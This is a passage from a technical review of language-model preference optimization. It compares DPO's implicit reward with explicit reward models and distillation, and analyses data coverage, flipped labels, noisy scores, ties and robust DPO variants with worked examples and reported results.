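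In longer responses, the effect on a paraphrase can be worse than neutral. The change in its implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the paraphrase and one from a training response. For tokens $a$ in the paraphrase and $b$ in the preferred response, with preceding texts $c_a$ and $c_b$, the similarity of the two preceding texts enters the sum with the coefficient

$$\rho=\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi(a\mid c_b)-\pi(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid c_a)\,\pi(v\mid c_b)$$

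where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. For "certainly" and "yes" in the example it is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4. When the coefficient is negative, a paraphrase in a similar context loses more reward than an unrelated response does. The rejected response contributes terms of the same form with the opposite sign, so its paraphrases can gain reward.

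The researchers found such a reversal in a small experiment in which they trained all the parameters. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers agreed in one of four fixed phrasings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed in one of four others. Both types of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On new phrasings of agreement and disagreement, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an extreme case because the training data had almost no variety of wording. With the varied responses of UltraFeedback, the implicit models stayed above 50% on paraphrases.

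The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. First, the implicit reward depends on the representations of intermediate tokens, while a standard explicit model uses only the final token's representation. Second, the implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. The gap remained when they removed either difference.

### Tests on other preference datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues had found a gap earlier, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained reward models on each of three preference datasets and tested them on five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two types were practically equal, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of experiments.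 The implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 at most.

These results are better evidence of a difference in generalization than Razin and colleagues' chat results, because the explicit models were not already more accurate on the training dataset. With Gemma-7B and Anthropic's dialogue data, for instance, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on the training dataset (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the others (66.3% against 68.3%). Lin and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each type.

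The two studies disagree about which reward does better when the test prompts cover a different subject from the training data. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, where the explicit reward did better. It also did better on RewardBench's reasoning problems after training on UltraFeedback, scoring 83.0% against 71.7% for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues trained on the same dataset but found that the implicit reward did better on RewardBench's mathematics and programming pairs. The amount of data may explain this difference, since Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 pairs and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. However, Lin and colleagues also found the implicit reward ahead on the reasoning problems, by 73.6% to 62.0%, after training on Chatbot Arena, a smaller set of human votes between chatbots.

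Results on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, are consistent with most of these findings. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model scored 55.4 on average, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models learned from different data, so the benchmark does not isolate the effect of using an implicit rather than an explicit reward.

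### A biased sample of preferences

All these tests measure how well a reward ranks given responses. Fisch and colleagues tested the policies themselves, using training data biased toward short or long summaries. They started with the summary pairs that their oracle had relabeled, in which the longer summary won 61% of the time. They counted a summary as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens. From these pairs they drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, with the longer summary winning 20% of the time in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. Every label still matched the oracle's judgment, so the bias came only from which pairs they selected.

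On each set, the researchers trained policies with DPO, IPO and four other methods:

- distillation from a single reward model trained on that set;
- the same distillation with a forward KL penalty, which makes it pessimistic;
- DPO with the same penalty;
- pessimistic distillation from an ensemble of five reward models.

They then measured how much each policy's average score from the oracle, which was the true reward in this experiment, exceeded the starting model's.

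Every method improved on the starting model. When the longer summary won in half of the pairs or fewer, all three forms of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When it won in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best. The sets that favored short summaries were harder because the oracle tended to favor long ones, so it only partly penalized policies that learned from the other sets to write long summaries.

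DPO with the penalty still performed worse than distillation, so pessimism alone does not explain the results. The single reward model's advantage over DPO is more puzzling, because it learned from the same biased pairs and had no other information about length. Its advantage must come from how it generalized or from the finite targets it gave the policy. Overfitting may have contributed, since the policies trained for the equivalent of more than five passes over the data, though the researchers limited it by choosing models on a validation set.

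The ensemble had additional information because the researchers had deliberately given its members different length biases. In the set most biased toward short summaries, the longer summary won in only 6,000 pairs. The member with the opposite bias needed data in which the longer summary won 80% of the time, so it could use those 6,000 pairs and only 1,500 of the others, or at most 7,500 distinct pairs. During training, the policy mostly followed the members whose bias was opposite to that of its data. An ensemble of checkpoints, built without knowledge of the bias, had brought no gain. A developer who knows about the bias could also run DPO on 6,000 pairs in which the longer summary won and 6,000 in which the shorter one won, but the researchers did not include this comparison.

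The advantage nearly disappeared on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO there, and distillation from the ensemble won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Against the starting model, the ensemble version won 65.8%, barely more than the 65.6% for a single reward model. Distillation seems to help mainly when the preference sample is misleading, though length was the only bias tested.

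### Responses that the data never covered

As earlier examples with answer C showed, a perfect fit to the training pairs leaves the probability of other responses open. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study how much of the response space the data must cover for a method to have a guarantee. They assume that the training responses come from the reference policy, and define global coverage as the condition that, for some constant $C$,

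$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{ and every response }y$$

Global coverage holds if the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least $1/C$. The researchers prove that without global coverage, DPO can return a policy whose implicit rewards are almost exactly right on the reference policy's responses, but whose KL-regularized objective is minus infinity. They prove a similar result for IPO.

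The sky example shows how this happens. Suppose that the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and the nonsensical answer C once in a billion times. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy has implicit rewards of 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B. If both fall by 0.05, the margin is still exactly 1, so the resulting policy still minimizes the losses of both reward distillation and DPO with unlimited labels. Even a regression on absolute scores would have a squared error of only 0.0025. But about 10% of the probability has moved to C, which greatly increases the KL penalty because C is so rare under the reference policy. The objective falls from 0.72 to −0.18, well below the reference policy's 0.5, even if C is no worse than B. If the reference policy never gave C at all, the penalty would be infinite.

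Online reinforcement learning has a better guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The gaps between the learned policies and the best one are at most of the order of

$$\text{DPO: }C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad\text{two-stage RLHF: }C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the global coverage constant and $C_{\text{near}}$ has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, that divergence is $2R/\beta$. The reason is that the policy RLHF finds must do at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective. Its average score can be at most $2R$ higher, so its KL penalty cannot exceed $2R$.

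The second constant is never larger than the first, but it can still be very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the KL divergence can be as high as 4. A policy within this limit could give one response half the time even if the reference policy gives it about 3,000 times less often. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the constant is reasonably small.

An oracle with bounded scores does not protect offline distillation in the same way. The scores limit the policy's implicit rewards on the training responses, but its implicit reward for C can be as high as the remaining probability allows. Song and colleagues did not analyze distillation and only conjectured that other offline methods based on pairs fail as DPO and IPO do. The calculation with answer C supports that conjecture, because distillation's loss is zero in that case.

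### When generalizing beyond the data helps

Moving probability to unseen responses can also improve a policy. Suppose the policy from the previous section, in which one number controls length, is trained on data that compare only medium and short answers. If the true reward of the medium answer is 1 higher, distillation and DPO with enough labels both set the margin between them to 1. This also gives the long answer an implicit reward 1 above the medium one's. With $\beta$ at 1 and equal starting probabilities, the long answer rises to 0.67, while both training responses become less likely, with the medium one falling to 0.24 and the short one to 0.09. This change is an improvement if answers keep getting better with length, but a mistake if the medium length is best.

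Song and colleagues simulated such a case with 100 responses, each described by 16 features that determined its reward. The preference data covered only 50 of them, excluding the best one. DPO and an online method both made the preferred responses less likely on average and the best response more likely. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality. The data therefore need to cover the features that determine the reward, as in the weaker coverage condition of Agarwal and colleagues. Developers can seldom check whether a language model's representations meet that condition.

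### What online samples add

Responses sampled from the current policy are useful in two ways. They show how far the policy has moved from the reference, and an oracle can score them. Song and colleagues isolated the first benefit with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

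The DPO loss uses the stored pairs, while the penalty uses fresh responses from the policy, which need no labels or scores. If the policy starts to write answer C, C appears in these samples and the penalty pushes the policy away from it.

On summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%. HyPO also reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. For a chat model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7% for HyPO, 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

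HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, so online training does more than control the divergence. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may also generalize better than DPO's implicit one. In the later experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, an answer checker judged the fresh responses, so both benefits were present.

The same penalty could be added to reward distillation. It would limit how much probability moves to unseen responses, but the policy would still not learn which of them are good.

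### Whether a distilled policy keeps its oracle's robustness

An ideal distilled policy's implicit rewards differ from its oracle's scores only by a constant for each prompt, as in the derivation of DPO and a lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Such a policy would therefore be as robust to paraphrasing as its oracle.

In practice, distillation trains on a finite set of responses, so its results again depend on the exact words in them. In the example with four one-word answers, suppose the oracle scores "yes" 1 point above "no". Distillation adjusts the weights for the same two words as DPO does. The two losses change the margin by different amounts but in the same direction, so "certainly" and "never" still end up with equal implicit rewards. The oracle may score "certainly" higher than "never", but the training data doesn't include that information.

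A developer can fix this by having the oracle score both words. The developer can paraphrase or translate the stored responses, or sample new ones from the policy, and score them without new human labels. DPO could use the same responses with labels from the oracle, so an explicit reward model helps whichever loss the developer chooses.

Lin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma-2B. They then had the DPO policy write eight responses to each of a new set of prompts, and picked the best and worst using either the explicit model or DPO's implicit reward. After two more rounds of DPO on these pairs, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The better reward thus produced a better policy on new prompts. But the policy learned from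 rankings of newly generated responses, so the result does not show how much robustness remains when a policy is trained by offline regression on scores.

The length experiment by Fisch and colleagues used offline regression, but it tested only one bias and did not change the prompts or the wording. Matrenok and colleagues found that REBEL and QRPO preserved ArmoRM's resistance to length bias better than DPO did, which is also encouraging but again limited to length. A test on news articles, covered in a later section, uses a method that learns from both scores and labels. None of these experiments compared a distilled policy's implicit reward with its oracle's on paraphrases and translations, a comparison that would answer the question directly.

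An oracle may be inaccurate on a subject it wasn't trained on. After chat training, the explicit reward models of Razin and colleagues were right on only 51.3% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Even a policy that learned perfectly from such scores on mathematics problems would learn almost nothing about which answers are correct. Before using an oracle on a new kind of prompt, a developer should therefore check its accuracy on a small set of labeled pairs of that kind.

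## Flipped labels, near-ties and wrong scores

Labels and scores can both be wrong, and the damage depends on whether the errors average out with more data. The table shows four cases for the two answers about the blue sky. A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and 73 in 100 annotators prefer A.

| Case | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Random flip | An annotator who prefers A marks B by mistake | The labels settle on too weak a preference for A |
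| Disagreement | 27 of 100 annotators really prefer B | The labels settle on the true preference |
| Random score error | The oracle scores A 0.3 too high one time and 0.3 too low the next | The errors cancel |
| Systematic score error | The oracle adds 0.5 to any answer that sounds confident | The error remains |

A near-tie is the extreme case of disagreement, in which two answers are about equally good and annotators split almost evenly.

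Mistakes and disagreement look alike in a dataset. Two careful annotators who each prefer A with probability 0.73 would agree only 61% of the time. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites human agreement of 59–68% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's scores. Mistakes, near-ties or differences in taste could each produce these figures. Collecting more labels for the same pair does not identify the cause either. If A wins 64% of the time, the true reward difference could be 1 with a fifth of the labels flipped, or 0.57 with none flipped.

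### How flips change DPO's target

Suppose that mistakes reverse each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. Let $p$ be the true probability that an annotator prefers A. A label for A comes either from someone who prefers A and marks it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and makes a mistake, so its probability is

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

The logistic loss is smallest where $\sigma(m)=q$. With enough labels, DPO therefore settles at the log-odds of $q$:

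$$m^*=\log\frac{e+(1-2e)\,p}{1-e-(1-2e)\,p}$$

In the sky example, flipping 20% of the labels reduces $q$ from 0.73 to 0.64 and the margin from 1 to 0.57. With $\beta$ at 0.5, A's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.76. The last column of the table gives the margin for a pair with a true reward difference of 5.

| Flip rate | Margin, true difference 1 | Probability of A | Margin, true difference 5 |
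|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the flip rate is below 50%, the better answer still ranks higher, but flips shrink large differences much more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no margin can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.28 would restore A's probability to 0.88, but the same change would be wrong for pairs with other reward differences. IPO is easier to correct because flips multiply all its average targets by $1-2e$. Multiplying $\tau$ by the same factor restores them.

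Uneven shrinkage also makes the preferences inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, flipping 20% of the labels shrinks each difference between neighbors from 1 to 0.57. The difference between the best and worst should then be 1.14, but it shrinks to 0.99. No set of rewards fits all three pairs, so the result depends on how often each pair occurs, as it does when the policy is misspecified.

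### An oracle trained on the same labels

An explicit reward model minimizes the same logistic loss as DPO. If it learns from the same flipped labels, its score gap for A and B also settles at 0.57, and a policy distilled from it answers A with probability 0.76. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, distillation has no advantage over DPO here.

On finite data, distillation from a reward model can gain by pooling evidence across pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, each with one clear and one vague answer, and the true reward difference is always 1. If each pair has one label and the flip rate is 20%, about 64 labels favor the clear answer and 36 the vague one. A policy that fitted every pair separately would move 36 margins in the wrong direction, and nothing would limit how far they moved because no pair has an opposing label. A reward model that scored answers only by their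 clarity would fit the same gap to every pair, $\log(64/36)$ or about 0.58. Distillation would then move all 100 margins in the right direction.

DPO's policy also shares parameters across pairs, so it pools evidence to some extent. The higher accuracy of explicit reward models on new wordings, described earlier, suggests that they pool evidence better, but those tests did not vary the flip rate. Pooling helps only if the mistakes are unrelated to the content. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer when they are tired, a reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

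### Ranking accuracy as the noise increases

Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyzed how often DPO, IPO and SLiC rank new pairs wrongly after a limited amount of training on noisy labels. In their model, the prompts form two groups with opposite preferred answers, such as "yes" and "no". The network's representations of each group cluster around one direction, and a number $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If the two directions are far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero for flip rates up to

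$$\frac12-C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $C$ a constant. With $C$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1 for illustration, 1,000 examples tolerate a flip rate of 25% and 10,000 tolerate 41%. At 50% the labels contain no information, and the expected error rate is 50%.

When the groups are harder to separate, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 2.8 times as many as with clean labels when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. Flips scale the average label down by $1-2e$, the same factor as in the formula for $q$, so it takes more labels to detect the same preference.

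Im and Li tested the theory on sets of statements that a model either should or should not endorse. They chose these over Anthropic's dialogue data, in which earlier studies had estimated 25–30% noise. They trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with each of the three losses, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate on statements about making acausal trades than on statements about removing safety precautions. The model's representations separated the two kinds of statement well in the acausal trade set, while the separation in the safety set was less than a third as large. An instruction-tuned version of the model was the most robust to flipped labels, and a 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust.

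They also studied another kind of noise, in which annotators choose a response with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is its true reward advantage over the alternative and a larger $\omega$ means less certain judgments. Accuracy declined similarly. This noise harms DPO's target less than flips do, because it divides every reward difference by the same $\omega$, which dividing $\beta$ by $\omega$ corrects exactly.

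A policy can be distorted even when its ranking accuracy is high. In the sky example with 40% flips, DPO still ranks A above B, which counts as correct, but A's probability is 0.59 instead of 0.88. The study also does not compare labels with scores, because it used only labels.

### Conservative and robust DPO

The first corrections assumed a single known flip rate $\varepsilon$. Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. As *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, describes it, cDPO replaces a certain label with a preference probability of $1-\varepsilon$:

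$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

For a pair with one label and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, cDPO's margin stops at 1.39 instead of growing without limit. This limits overfitting but does not undo the flips. When a pair has many labels, cDPO shrinks a preference that the flips have already shrunk. In the sky example, its target probability is $0.2+0.6\times0.64=0.58$, and A ends with probability 0.66, further from the ideal 0.88 than ordinary DPO's 0.76.

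Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan removed this bias with robust DPO (rDPO), which they introduced in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). It subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss, averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. With enough data, the margin in the sky example returns to 1. On small datasets, though, the correction makes overfitting worse than under DPO. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ it adds 1/3 to the weight of every label, so a label still has a large effect on the policy even when the policy already ranks the pair the same way. For a pair with a single label, the loss falls toward minus infinity as the margin grows.

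Both corrections also work for training an explicit reward model, and Chowdhury and colleagues point this out for their own correction. A developer who knows the flip rate can therefore correct the oracle first and then distill from its scores. Estimating that rate requires outside evidence, such as a sample of pairs that experts have checked.

Protecting against noisy labels can reduce performance when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested DPO on a planning task for health workers. Without added noise, ordinary DPO scored 55.0 and the paper's robust variant scored 35.3. With a low level of added noise, ordinary DPO scored 45.0 and the robust variant scored 63.9.

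### Methods that judge each pair

Later methods try to identify wrong labels. *ROPO* (2024) points out that DPO can amplify wrong labels because it gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the policy disagrees with. ROPO weakens the gradient from these pairs and filters out the most suspicious ones.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate differ between pairs. Their method, FA-DPO, puts the formula for $q$ inside the loss and estimates $e$ for each pair with a small logistic model. The logistic model's inputs can include the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is and the policy's implicit rewards. If the policy favors the response the label rejects by a margin of 5, the label has a weight of 0.99 under DPO, but 0.02 under FA-DPO with an estimated flip rate of 20%.

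The researchers trained Pythia-1B on two datasets after flipping 10–40% of the labels according to features of the pairs, not at random. On a dialogue dataset with large differences in quality, flipping 10% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate against the starting model from 87.0% to 34.1%. FA-DPO's win rate was 88.9% with 10% flipped and 78.6% with 40% flipped. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% lowered the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but its win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. FA-DPO's win rate was 69.8%. The test favors FA-DPO because a logistic model produced the flips, and the flip rates closely tracked response length. FA-DPO estimated those rates with a logistic model of length.

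Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, it is flipped, or the pair is a tie. Each possibility has its own loss: the DPO loss, the DPO loss for the opposite label, and a loss that pulls the policy margin toward zero. The margin, standardized against recent batches, determines the weight of each loss. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins contain little information at first. On 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark, with 30% of training labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way won 61.9% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels. ROPO won 56.9%. Removing the option of treating a label as flipped lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%.

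There is a limit to how well any such method can detect mistakes. In the sky example with 20% flips, about 36 of 100 labels favor B. Roughly 15 of them are mistakes and 21 come from people who really prefer B, so reversing every label for B would do more harm than good. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this limit. Even if the true reward difference $d$ is known, and flipped labels are as common as correct ones, a test based on one label errs with probability at least

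$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 0.7% for a difference of 5. Finding every flip among $n$ pairs requires differences on the order of $\log n$, about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the label is trusted, 0.5 means it is ignored, and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly ranks the two answers the other way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with randomly flipped labels, using three random seeds. A public reward model judged the answers. The table gives win rates, in percent, against DPO trained without added flips.

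| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The results for cDPO and rDPO fit the calculations above. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO do very well, but detecting flipped labels can explain only part of their success. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others, so at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance. Cho and colleagues found better detection in their own tests, where a flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also beat DPO on data with no added flips. They may be correcting errors already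 present in UltraFeedback, or preventing the policy from fitting every label too closely.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to weight the preference pairs. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back, and the network learns weights that make the policy's preferences agree on both versions. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped at random. On Reddit summaries, it won about 61% of comparisons with ordinary DPO at every rate. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it won 65%, 74% and 41%. At the highest flip rate there were many ties, and the learned weights hardly distinguished flipped pairs (0.50) from the rest (0.52). A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by the probability the policy gives its label, did about as well on summaries at 30% flips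 but worse at 20% and 40%.

cDPO lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won, both in the same experiments and in those of Luo and colleagues. But when Xu and colleagues flipped labels in a way related to length, cDPO beat DPO on Pythia-1B at every flip rate. A method's rank therefore depends on how the experimenters create the noise. None of these comparisons includes reward distillation.

### Errors in the scores

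Let an oracle's score gap be the true reward difference $g$ plus an error $\xi$. If the error averages zero and does not depend on the pair, the expected distillation loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(g+\xi-m)^2\big]=(g-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$$

The variance does not depend on the policy, so the best margin is still $g$. Random score error therefore does not bias the target, but random flips shrink DPO's target no matter how many labels there are.

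It can still take many scores for the errors to average out. If each score in the sky example has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.71. A's probability would typically end between 0.64 and 0.97 after a single scoring, and between 0.85 and 0.91 after 25 independent scorings. A language model that samples its grades can score the same answer 25 times, but a frozen reward model returns the same score each time, so its errors can average out only across different responses, and only if the policy treats those responses as similar.

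The property also depends on the squared loss. NVIDIA's RPO converts the score gap to a probability with the logistic function, and averaging after that step pulls the target toward zero. With the same noise, its margin would settle at about 0.90 instead of 1. If the oracle's scores are used only to label the winner, DPO's margin is too large instead. A gets the higher noisy score 92% of the time, so DPO's margin settles at 2.46 and A's probability at 0.99. Without noise, the margin would grow without limit.

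A systematic error behaves differently. If the oracle's gap is always off by $b$, the margin settles at $g+b$, and the log-odds of A against B shift by

$$\frac{b}{\beta}$$

Suppose the oracle gives B an extra 0.5 for sounding confident. With $\beta$ at 0.5, this lowers A's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a true reward difference of only 0.2, A's ideal probability is also 0.88, but the same extra 0.5 lowers it to 0.05. Scoring the answers again does not help, because the oracle makes the same mistake each time, and scoring more answers of the same kind reinforces the mistake in the trained model.

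Turning wrong scores into preference labels removes an error only if it is too small to change which response wins. Suppose an oracle underestimates response A's lead over response B by 0.5. If the true difference is 1, the label still favors A. If the true difference is 0.2, the label favors B every time, and DPO keeps widening the margin in B's favor, while distillation stops at 0.3. Human labels avoid the oracle's errors, but annotators have systematic errors of their own.

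One defense is to lower scores that rest on little evidence. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026) assume that each estimated reward could be off by up to $\kappa(y)$ and optimize for the worst case. The solution multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Because $\kappa$ is larger for responses that few comparisons connect to the rest, it accounts for sampling error but not for a bias that all annotators share. In a small grid world, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and violated 73% fewer constraints. In a test on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, it left preference accuracy unchanged at 58%.

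Few experiments add noise to scores. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, added normally distributed errors to UltraFeedback's scores and trained six models with a regression on single responses. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B against a model trained only by imitation, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Standard deviation of the added error | Win rate |
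|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 87.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.7% |

The decline is gentle, and the slight rise at 0.1 suggests that differences of half a point mean little. But the paper does not make clear whether the errors were added before or after the scores were rescaled from their original 0–10 range to a standard deviation of 1, and this affects how severe the test was.

The method's targets also make it unusually insensitive to the scores. It estimates the partition function by summing over only the stored responses, so their target probabilities add up to 1. A 100-token response to which the reference policy gives an average probability of 0.3 per token has a log-probability of −120. The targets require raising it by an amount of that order, so a score error of 1 hardly matters. Ordinary reward distillation has targets about as large as the score gaps, so it may be less robust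 to such errors.

Faye and colleagues did not train DPO on the noisy scores. A fair comparison would train DPO directly on a corrupted set of human labels and distill from a reward model trained on the same set. Fisch and colleagues compared the two methods on shared data in their length experiment, but they biased the selection of pairs and left every label correct.

### Near-ties and equal scores

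Many pairs have no clear winner. *TODO* (2024), which proposes training on ties as well as wins, reports equal scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's 383,000 pairs and in 12.1% of a widely used subset with one pair per prompt. Users declared a tie in 29.4% of a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Near-ties are even more common. When Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by at most half a point, 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs remained.

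DPO requires each pair to have a winner, so when two responses have equal scores, someone has to pick one arbitrarily or drop the pair.

| Loss | Target for the policy margin |
|---|---|
| DPO, one arbitrary label | None, since the margin can grow without limit |
| IPO, one arbitrary label | The same as for a clear win |
| Reward distillation, REBEL and NVIDIA's RPO | 0 |
| QRPO | 0, through the same target for both responses |

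When the target is zero, the distillation loss is $m^2$, which still trains the model to keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities at its value under the reference policy. This is right if the responses are equally good, but GPT-4's scores are coarse, so two responses can get the same score even when one is better. Distillation then trains the model to ignore a difference that a careful human labeler might have noticed.

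DPO can also learn from ties if its preference model includes them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested two such variants on translation and summarization. For translation, the researchers treated the two translations with the closest automatic quality scores as a tie. Adding these pairs with ordinary labels made DPO worse, but adding them as ties did not harm the variants and kept the policy closer to the reference model. When Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with equal-score pairs, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. PLC-DPO's tie weight also rose with human disagreement, but only from 0.08 for unanimous pairs to 0.10 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* instead trains the policy on both reward scores and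 labels, so it can also learn how strong each preference is.

A simpler remedy is to drop doubtful pairs. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, a separately trained reward model's scores matched about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. Removing the mismatched pairs from the preference datasets in the study improved DPO on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model. But the filtered data inherit some of the reward model's systematic errors, because the filter tends to remove correct labels that contradict those errors.

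## Training on scores and preference labels together

A human label and an oracle's scores can disagree about the same pair, so a method that trains on both has to settle such conflicts. The most direct way is to add the two losses for the same policy margin $m$, with $g$ as the score gap and $\lambda$ as the weight on the scores:

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\lambda\,(g-m)^2$$

The squared term keeps the margin finite, and $\lambda$ determines which signal has more influence. The table shows where the margin settles for a pair whose only label favors A.

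| Oracle's score gap, A minus B | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| −1 | −0.67 | 0.68 |

How much the preference labels add depends on whether the oracle was trained on them. Labels it wasn't trained on are new evidence. If it was trained on the same labels, it already reflects them, so using them again mainly brings back what it failed to fit, which is partly real preference and partly noise that it had averaged out.

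### How DRDO works

*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (October 2024, last revised January 2025) introduces Direct Reward Distillation and policy-Optimization (DRDO), which combines scores and preference labels less directly, by training two outputs of the same network.

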